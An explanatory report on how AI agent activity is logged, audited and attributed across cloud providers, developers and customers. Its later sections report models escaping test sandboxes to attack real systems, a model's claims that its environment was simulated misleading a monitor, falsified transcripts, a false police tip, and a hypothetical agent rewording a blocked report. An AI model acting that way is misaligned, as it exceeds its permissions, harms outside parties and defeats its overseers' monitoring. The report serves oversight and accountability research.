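# Hard-to-audit computing environments and the attribution of AI system activity

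## What it means to audit and attribute AI activity

Auditing an AI system's activity means reconstructing what the system did and checking that against a rule. Attributing an action means establishing which system and which people were behind it. Both depend on records, which tend to be split among the company that made the AI, the business that uses it and the owner of the servers. Much of the activity also takes place in rented clouds, private data centres and AI companies' internal research systems, where hardly any outsiders can look.

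*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual framing of the problem. It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, how and why. The paper compares the need for visibility to the need to oversee people who act for others, as when employers review their staff, shareholders commission audits of management, or citizens file freedom-of-information requests. It assesses three ways to get this information: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that investigators can consult after an incident.

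### The parties behind one action

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question and some documents, into an output, usually text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who has them can run the model on any suitable machine without asking the developer.

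On its own, a model only produces outputs. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps. Software around the model passes its output to tools (a browser, a command line, an email account), feeds the results back in, and repeats this until the task ends or something stops it. A run is one such task from start to finish. A transcript is the step-by-step record of a run, including the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. Agents can also start other agents, so a single instruction may lead to many runs.

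Several parties can be involved in one of those tool calls. A compute provider rents out processors, servers or data-centre capacity, sometimes using chips that another firm owns. A reseller buys computing time or access to models and sells it on, often under its own brand. The developer trained the model, the operator runs the AI system and sets its task, and the end user types the requests or receives the results. One company can fill nearly all of these roles, as when an AI company runs its own agent in its own data centre. At the other extreme, a shop with a customer-service bot may know only the firm that bills it.

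The chain is often long. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Many companies that sell agents therefore did not train the underlying model. Products that let businesses assemble their own agents add another party to the chain. The platform's provider cannot foresee every way customers will use an agent, and those customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

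### Four questions that attribution can ask

Suppose a city has a web page where residents report dangerous buildings. One night it receives a report that a supporting wall in a restaurant has cracked. The city closes the restaurant for a day, and an inspector finds the wall sound. The report came from an AI agent that a lettings company had bought from a software firm, which builds agents on another company's model and runs them on rented servers. An employee of the lettings company had told the agent to "deal with" a backlog of tenants' complaints, and it reported a complaint about a noise behind the plaster as a cracked supporting wall. Nobody had asked for a false report, and the city doesn't know any of this.

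The city's web server has logged the time, the text of the form and an internet address. The address belongs to the compute provider, and the software firm was running, say, three hundred agents for sixty customers behind it. To identify the run, somebody has to match the form to one tool call in one transcript. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard. The affected service sees the actions, and the company that hosts the model holds logs that it can tie to an account, but neither can link the two on its own. The paper cites the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was attributed only after the victim's investigation and OpenAI's had connected.

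Even the right transcript may not show **which model** was used, because a platform may route requests among several models and log only the product's name. Nine of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined explicitly let customers choose among models from different providers, and HubSpot's agent builder selects the model automatically. Identifying the model matters because a fault in it can recur for every other customer who uses it, while a fault in one company's instructions probably affects only that company. But knowing that it was a GPT or Claude model does little to identify who was responsible, since a large part of the industry uses those models.

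The developer can look up the account behind a model call, but the account holder may not be the operator. In the example, the account belongs to the software firm, so even a flawless search of the developer's logs identifies the wrong business. Chocron and colleagues assume in their formal model that the operator holds the account. That assumption fails when the account belongs to a reseller, and someone then has to ask the reseller who the operator is. A thief who used a stolen credential (a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission) would cause the same mismatch between account holder and operator.

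The operator was the lettings company, but the person responsible could be the employee who wrote a careless instruction, whoever decided that the agent could submit forms without approval, the software firm that sold it with that setting, or conceivably a tenant who had planted text in a complaint to steer the agent. Records help to identify that person, but the answer also depends on who owed what duty to whom, which no transcript contains. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent-identity system built for China. It argues that legal responsibility needs two separate links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to a legal person, which a court or similar proceeding then joins. It also warns that the second link may lead to a straw man, a definite person who is not the party responsible.

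Investigators of computer break-ins faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George has taken control of her machine from Greece. He works for a Russian crime group whose head, Sergey, recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service who complained about the facility that was attacked. Karen's computer, George, and perhaps someone above Sergey are all reasonable answers to "who did it?", and identifying one does not by itself identify the next.

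Agents add a run and a model to the scheme, between the machine and the human, and in the restaurant case no human pressed the keys. Lin's practical advice still applies that the answer to look for depends on what the person asking wants to do. If the city only wants the reports to stop, identifying the account is enough. The restaurant owner who wants compensation needs to identify a legal person. The developer who wants to fix a fault needs the model and the transcript, and may not care about the name.

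### Logs, auditability and accountability

Keeping logs is not enough to make AI activity easy to audit and attribute. A log is any automatic record of events, and it may be incomplete or altered. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes logs from auditability and accountability. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an authorised party to reconstruct and check what it did. Accountability is the goal, and it is achieved when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with a policy and who is responsible if it did not.

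A system can log a great deal and still not be auditable. If the software firm's log has an entry for "form submitted, 03:12" without the text of the form, an auditor can see that a form was submitted but not what it said. If a filter blocked the agent's first attempt and the agent reworded the report to get it through, a log that holds only the successful submission makes the evasion look like ordinary work.

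Nian and colleagues write the result of a defensible audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding (complied or violated), r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record. If any part is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. Suppose a policy π requires certain fields, such as "who approved this step". They prove that if even one of those fields is missing from every step that could bear on the policy, the finding is neither "complied" nor "violated" but undecidable, however many events the log contains. They concede that this result is not deep, but it means that the people who design the log's format decide, perhaps without noticing, which rules anyone can later enforce.

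The proposition covers only rules that a machine can check against the record, such as "No form goes to a public authority without human approval." It does not cover "Do not file false reports," because somebody has to inspect what a report describes to know whether it is false.

Nian and colleagues' central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, seems a little too strong. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation, using platform records, financial trails and legal process, is good enough for individual incidents, but argue that it cannot keep up with the number of them. Nian and colleagues also report a method that plants a statistical signal in agents' text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. With all the agents' names removed, it still attributed between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent correctly, against at most 4.2 per cent for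 the methods they compared it with. This is much worse than having a proper record, but still of some use. Their claim holds in a weaker form, which is that without auditability, accountability is slow and depends a good deal on luck.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand its decisions. A developer could publish long documents about a model's training and still not know what one agent did at a given time. An auditor can also check the actions of a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

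### Three conditions, and where they fail

An audit can go ahead only if a record exists, the record deserves trust, and somebody entitled to read it actually does.

Whether a record exists is partly a matter of choice. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some AI companies already offered business customers terms under which the companies kept no logs. An untrustworthy record is harder to notice than a missing one. A database table that the operator's own staff can edit is convenient to run but weak as evidence, and only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records in a way that would reveal tampering. The reader of the records should also be independent under the definition used by Verma and colleagues, who describe an audit as both independent and systematic. They observe that outsiders give little credit to a company's audits of itself, partly because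 the company rarely shares the results. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a plain-language summary of the 2024 paper of the same title, Chan stresses that somebody also needs a process for acting on the information.

In 2024, the existence of a record looked like the easiest of these to secure. Chan and colleagues focused on deployers, the companies that run an agent or its underlying model as a service, because they could already see its inputs and outputs. Agents at the time sometimes failed at simple tasks. Products have since multiplied, and 24 of the 30 in Staufer and colleagues' index were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Some browser agents now work through a whole task with little chance for the user to intervene. Companies providing these services can also see less than before. Chocron and colleagues point out that a company hosting only the model sees the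 calls to that model, but not the agent's tools, its machine or its effects on the outside world. Identifiers have not made up for this loss of visibility, since the index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is AI for 21 of the 30 products.

On **rented servers**, the compute provider knows which customer rented the machine, but the customer holds the transcripts and may be free to delete them. Chan and colleagues suggested that compute providers could look for very large deployments and ask what they were for. That check would have missed the agent that reported the restaurant, because an agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere needs little computing power of its own.

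**Private installations** run inside an organisation's own facilities, and an air-gapped one has no connection to outside networks. Their logs may be excellent, but no outside company holds a second copy to compare them with, and an investigator has to be given access to the site.

When people run a downloaded model on their own hardware, there may be no vendor or account, and no log unless they choose to keep one. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the scope of their method. Chan remarks that users are then responsible for keeping records, which does not address users who mean harm. The only independent evidence may be what the affected website stored.

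The last setting is **internal deployment**, the use of a model inside the company that developed it. Chan and colleagues counted this as deployment in 2024, though the organisations they singled out were banks and cloud companies. Attention has since moved to AI developers. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Kwon and Casper write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, and that some may have permission to change code or launch training runs.

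The developer may be better placed than anyone to answer all four questions about such a system, because it can hold the model, the machines and the logs at once. It is also the operator and, unless it invites somebody in, the only auditor. Outsiders can learn about a public product even if its developer discloses nothing, because users complain, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors pay attention. An internal system gets no such outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper write that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, so they may not know that there is a record to ask for.

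## What cloud providers, AI companies and customers can each see

Who can see an agent's activity depends mostly on where the model runs and who operates the servers. Five arrangements cover most cases. In the table, "hardware measurements" are readings such as a server's power consumption, its processor load and how much data it exchanges with other machines.

| Arrangement | Account data | Prompts and outputs | Network traffic and hardware measurements | Who can stop the activity |
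|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used through its developer's interface | Developer | Customer; also the developer, often for 30 days, unless the contract rules out storage | Developer, and its compute provider if it rents servers | Developer, by blocking the account; customer |
| Developer's model served inside another company's cloud | Cloud company, sometimes also the developer | Customer; also the cloud company or the developer, depending on who runs the service | Cloud company | Whoever runs the service; customer |
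| Rented bare servers | Compute provider | Customer only | Compute provider has traffic volumes and power; customer has the rest | Compute provider, by cutting off the machine or account; customer |
| Private or air-gapped installation | The organisation itself; suppliers know what they sold | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| Open weights on one's own machine | Usually nobody | The user, if the user keeps them | The user; an internet provider can see connections to outside sites | The user |

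Customers leave the fullest record with an outside company when they use a model through its developer's interface. This is usually an API, which lets one company's software send prompts to another's and receive outputs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. In the restaurant case, such a log would contain the text of the false report, because the model wrote it, but would not show whether the form reached the city.

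When a developer's model runs in another company's cloud, who holds the records depends on the contract. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data on Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud) and one of two Google Cloud services, while the cloud company processes it on the other Google service and on Amazon Bedrock. An investigator who knows only that an agent used "Claude on Google Cloud" therefore can't tell which company to ask for the records.

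Published terms can also leave readers unsure who has access to data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, data retained from its most capable models on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. But Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* requires customers who use two of those models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to turn on sharing of that data with Anthropic. Both can be true if Anthropic analyses the data within Google's cloud. A reader of only Anthropic's page might conclude that Google alone had access.

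In a private installation, the supplier usually cannot see how its software is used after delivery. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged, in a statement about its work for Israel's defence ministry, that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. It also could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. On a classified network, a supplier's engineer may need a government clearance to work, and may then know things that the engineer cannot tell the employer. A supplier can refuse to renew a contract, but it has no way to shut down machines it can't access.

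When a model's weights are open, the developer may have no contract to end, and it cannot recall files that people have downloaded. The only outsiders able to interfere may be those the agent contacts, such as a website that blocks the agent's address.

### Why compute providers see little

Compute providers own the machines and can turn them off, but they know little about what runs on them. They designed the service that way because few businesses would otherwise put confidential data on someone else's computers.

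Cloud providers isolate tenants, the customers who share a data centre, from one another. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and keeps each tenant's code and data separate from the others'. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this isolation also separates the customer from the provider. A customer can also rent a whole server as "bare metal" and control all the software on it. The provider then controls the network but usually has no monitoring software of its own on the server.

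Encryption further limits what the provider can see. Customers can encrypt stored files and network connections with keys the provider does not hold. Data usually has to be readable in memory while a processor works on it, though some newer processors protect it even then.

Contracts and privacy law restrict what a provider may do with the access it still has. Providers typically promise not to access customers' data without permission unless they need to keep the system running or the law compels them. They also typically audit their own employees' access. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to have a legal basis for each purpose they use personal data for. A provider therefore cannot automatically use its billing records to monitor customers.

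Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews with six cloud providers in late 2023 and early 2024 to work out what providers collect. Providers have customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, though a dishonest customer can fake much of this. They also know which hardware the customer rented and for how many hours, which the customer can hardly falsify. Providers generally measure power and traffic across a cluster (a group of linked servers), and some also measure activity inside each server. A customer can disguise these readings, but doing so would probably reduce performance. Providers do not normally retain or inspect the customer's code and data.

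### What a bill reveals

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips, a type of AI processor made by Nvidia, for 30 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations (single multiplications or additions) per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so at full speed the customer would get

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

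Processors spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total comes to roughly 10²⁵.

Only the full-speed figure is an upper limit, because the 40 per cent figure rests on an assumption. Even that limit depends on the number format, since the chip's peak speed about doubles with 8-bit numbers. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. This implies a peak of 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, which would put the example customer's total at about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Two honest analysts could therefore produce estimates from the same invoice that differ by a factor of 1.6.

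A bill is most useful for showing what a customer could not have done. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. These chips could not have performed that many operations in 30 days, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers.

The bill is much less useful for working out what the customer actually did. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text), and inference takes about two. For a model with 100 billion weights, 10²⁵ operations could therefore train it on about 17 trillion tokens or process 50 trillion tokens for its users. The bill would be the same in both cases, though measurements inside the cluster may help to tell them apart. If an average agent run took a million tokens, that bill could cover 50 million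 runs.

### Providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues argue that providers should nevertheless act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Regulators largely depend on developers' own reports, and developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. A provider could check some of those reports against records it already has. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and few companies can supply them. A regulator would therefore deal with few providers, and each provider with few customers.

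Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers declare and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work when they verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Compute providers' records would link computing to real companies and people, which would help with attribution after an incident. A provider could keep the details confidential until an investigation or court case required them, and go to the regulator only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

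A provider can easily close a customer's account at once, but it cannot tell which model is running without looking at the customer's code or data, so it cannot stop one model and leave the rest running. In the restaurant case, the compute provider might have had to shut down three hundred agents to stop one.

Heim and colleagues discuss the main objections, including that governments could use such a scheme for surveillance. They cite a US surveillance law under which the government ordered Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts in 2022, and a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist intelligence work. They answer that oversight would apply only to a few companies with enormous workloads, and would mostly cover quantities rather than content.

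That is a fair answer for training runs, but not for tracing agents, which often need little computing power of their own. To cover agents, providers would have to verify and keep records on a great many ordinary customers, and the objection would then apply in full.

A developer could also avoid being reported by splitting a training run among several providers so that none of them sees enough to report. Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold set just above today's largest models would make this impractical. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computation, so the developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below the threshold. Moving the whole run to a country with laxer rules is harder to prevent, and they concede that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it. They consider selling advanced chips only to countries that take part, but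 warn that this could hurt the US chip industry.

Developers with their own data centres pose a different problem, because no independent company has billing records of their computing use. For these developers, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator.

### Microsoft's review of Israeli military use of Azure

In 2025 Microsoft had to find out how a large customer, Israel's defence ministry, was using its Azure cloud without looking at the ministry's data. Employees and the public had raised concerns about press reports that the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI services to target people in Gaza. Microsoft's review, for which it also engaged an outside firm, included interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents. In May the company announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to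 harm people, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the Israeli army's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had stored audio of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a segregated area of Azure. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes.

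The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, which the reporters equated with about 200 million hours of audio. That conversion implies 128 kilobits per second, a rate more typical of music than of phone calls, so the same space could hold considerably more hours of conversation. The data could also be something other than audio, and the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Like a figure for computation, a figure for storage shows how much was used but not what it was used for.

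Accounts differ on what Microsoft knew. It told the Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. One of +972 Magazine's intelligence sources thought the purpose was easy to guess once a spy agency had explained it was running out of room for audio files. Leaked documents described daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

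Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a new review with technical consultants. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never accessed the ministry's content. Microsoft's records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

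The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, a stronger claim than the one in Smith's message. The use of storage and AI services is consistent with surveillance, but the reviewers had not opened any files to check.

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything, according to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon commented. If this account is right, the worry about customers moving is well founded, and they may be able to do so by switching to a competitor, without finding a country with laxer rules.

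Microsoft completed the inquiry in June 2026 without changing its findings, and The Decoder noted that the contents of the data remained unexamined. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it makes deals with security agencies. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company will also change how it oversees employees who hold clearances from foreign governments. Employee oversight seems the right thing to change, since the first review relied heavily on interviews with employees and found nothing.

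### Zero data retention

AI companies also agree to limit what they can see. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which a company does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want it because they have promised confidentiality to their own clients.

Under ZDR, AI companies can still screen requests and keep some records. The model has to process each prompt, so automated checks can run at that moment and block a request. Anthropic retains the results from its safety classifiers, programs that sort text into harmless and potentially harmful. OpenAI retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. Account and billing records also remain. An investigator might still learn that an account was active on a given night and that a classifier had flagged something, but could not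 read what the agent wrote.

Many features, including some that agents rely on, need storage and so fall outside ZDR. When Anthropic hosts the agent as well as the model, it keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also excludes its API for agents from ZDR. But an operator that runs the agent on its own machines and only calls the model under ZDR may hold the only transcript. The developer can therefore have very different evidence about two agents that do the same thing, because their operators bought different products.

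A customer that chooses zero data retention (ZDR) may also lose records of its own employees' work. Anthropic's compliance interface for business customers stores transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for six years by default, but it does not capture local sessions under ZDR.

In 2026 Anthropic began restricting ZDR for its strongest models, because some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. Since 9 June it has required data from these models, which it calls Covered Models, to be retained for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Other Claude models remain available under ZDR. By default, no employee can read the retained data. A small group of reviewers can open it in some cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records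 each access.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks compare related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in another version, on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies, but they soon converged. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement, in which monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account and the customer's staff review the flags. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable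 models under ordinary ZDR.

OpenAI's terms also contain exceptions. With written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs, which its staff may not read unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also keep content its classifiers have flagged and let staff read it.

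Google's logging rules depend on both the model and the contract. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log prompts for up to 90 days if a classifier detects suspicious activity, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. It lists one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), as a "Google Frontier Model", for which it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's part of the cloud. It considers this compatible with zero data retention (ZDR) for customers with a master agreement, because its staff are not allowed to review the logs. For Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and four families of GPT models, it logs everything for up to 30 days unless the model's developer approves an exemption.

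A Google customer who wants ZDR must also change some settings. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Gemini models by default cache inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. Google's Deep Research agent keeps session data for seven days. Customers can delete a session early but cannot turn the storage off.

Storage under the customer's control is better for an investigator than none, but it leaves the evidence with the customer, who may be under investigation. If a thief used the customer's credentials, the customer is a victim and has good reason to help. Anthropic gives such thefts as one reason for its monitoring. But a customer that had told its agent to do something illegal would have good reason to delete the data, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained in its announcement what would prevent that.

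## How records of agent activity are made, lost and protected

Someone has to create evidence of an agent's activity, keep it and protect it from changes, no matter who ends up holding it. One action by an agent can leave entries in half a dozen logs, and the people who set up those logs rarely planned for anyone to read them together.

### One tool call, step by step

In the restaurant case, the model only produced structured text that named a tool ("submit form") and gave its parameters, the address of the web page and the wording of the report. The agent software checked this text against whatever permissions the operator had set and passed it to a browser on a rented machine. The browser sent the form over the network to the city's server, which stored the report and returned a confirmation page. The agent software added that page to the transcript and gave it to the model as input for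 its next step.

| Step | Record it can produce | Who usually holds it | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sets the task | Instruction or approval | Operator, or the firm that supplies the agent | What the agent then did |
| The model writes the tool call | Time, account, model version, prompt and output | Developer | Whether any software carried out the call |
| The agent software checks and runs the call | Transcript and permission decisions | Operator or software firm | What the outside service did with it |
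| The browser or command line acts | Programs started and files changed | Whoever controls the machine | The instruction behind the action |
| The request crosses the network | Time, addresses and volume of data | Owner of the network | The content, if encrypted |
| The outside service receives it | Time, address, any account used, and the form itself | The service | The run, the model and the operator |

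An investigator needs the time, the run, the model version, the credential, the instruction, the action and the result. No single log in the table reliably records all seven, so the investigator has to combine several. Matching entries by time works poorly when three hundred agents share an internet address, because two agents may submit forms in the same second and the clocks on different machines rarely agree perfectly.

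*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a better way to join separate records. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, and every request carries a shared trace identifier. In the paper's example, an agent called agent-42 creates a calendar event for user-123 at 10:00 on 14 May 2026. The record contains the trace identifier, a pointer to the user's original request, the chain of delegation from user to agent, and the permission in force (writing to the calendar, until 11:00). It has no field for the model version or the result. The record is only an illustration, but it shows that a format that looks sensible can easily omit something an investigator will want.

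They also want the service to record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". If the agent in the restaurant case had told its operator that it had reported a noise, the city's copy of the form would contradict that account.

The shared identifier puts privacy at risk, because anyone who collects it from several services can track a user across them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it.

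### How records get lost

Engineers usually log whatever helps them find faults. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that audit is a different activity and "not logging tagged for compliance". On this view, an audit record is evidence that the system produces for every decision, designed for auditors, regulators and the people who respond to incidents. It also preserves the whole chain of delegation, whereas existing access-control software typically keeps only the most recent caller. Tallam's trial software could reconstruct the evidence in every test, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents.

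Many organisations lack even the ordinary logs they think they have. Brandy Wityak, who handles complex incidents at the security firm LevelBlue, described the problem in *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, a July 2026 Help Net Security interview about employees who use AI tools without approval. On many occasions, her team asked for logs and heard three days later that the client could not find them or had never stored them. Some clients believed they had recorded the events in question but had never done so.

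Shared credentials make a complete log much less useful. If the software firm gives all three hundred agents the same password for a website, the website records one account name for all of them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz say an agent that signs its records should use a key tied to its own identity, never a long-lived shared one.

To save money, a busy system may store only a sample of its events. A sample is fine for measuring average speed, but an investigator needs the record of one particular event. If the system keeps one entry in a hundred at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that it discards the one for the false report. The unit of sampling also matters. If a run has 20 relevant steps and the system keeps each step independently with probability 0.1, the full sequence survives once in 10²⁰ runs, whereas it survives once in ten if the system keeps whole runs with the same probability.

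Most logs overwrite their oldest entries, and Wityak said that this begins to destroy evidence from the moment of the incident. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what left a company and when, but they are also likely to disappear first, often before her team has started work. Evidence in a computer's memory is even more fragile, since anything the user does next may overwrite it. When different companies hold the records, investigators can reconstruct the full chain of events only until the shortest retention period ends. If the transcript is kept for a year, the developer's log for 30 days and the firewall log for 14, the full chain is lost after two weeks. Some laws set minimum retention periods, but they do not cover every record in the chain.

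Agents often run on temporary machines, which the operator's software creates for one task and erases afterwards. Erasing the machine improves security by removing passwords and confidential files, but it also removes any log stored there. The agent software therefore has to copy log entries elsewhere during the run, because a run that crashes may never reach a copying step at the end.

A log that the agent can write to is weak evidence even if it survives. An agent may damage a log without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting it as clutter when told to free up disk space. Deliberate changes are a practical concern too, as OpenAI's problem with falsified transcripts in 2026 showed. Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's record of itself can be useful for monitoring, but argue that it cannot settle a dispute with an outside party.

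### Records that nobody read

In 2026, Anthropic took months to notice what was in records it already had. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models in these evaluations were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

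Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic identified all three within a day of starting to look. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular, the partner whose evaluations were involved, could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

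Anthropic's search of the transcripts was also incomplete. The company disclosed in September that it had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found these runs, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, that run ended only when the model used up its token allowance.

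Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 per cent) to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but Claude would not have reviewed a run whose transcript showed none of those signs.

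According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), nobody had noticed earlier because the company monitored only some high-risk evaluations as they ran and, for the most part, only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that can block a tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

A monitor or a person can read a transcript and still misunderstand it. Anthropic tested several monitors on the first three incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a new set that read the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, involving Claude Mythos 5. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's human reviewers made similar mistakes in separate work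 on training environments, where they dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

A transcript is good evidence of what an agent did but considerably weaker evidence of why. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

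#### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A less dangerous case shows the same delay. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. In the message, the sender claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect, and that the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Its instructions ruled out logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

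Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the two sides met the next day, and that Anthropic had by then ended the automated test. The police had not known about the tip. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

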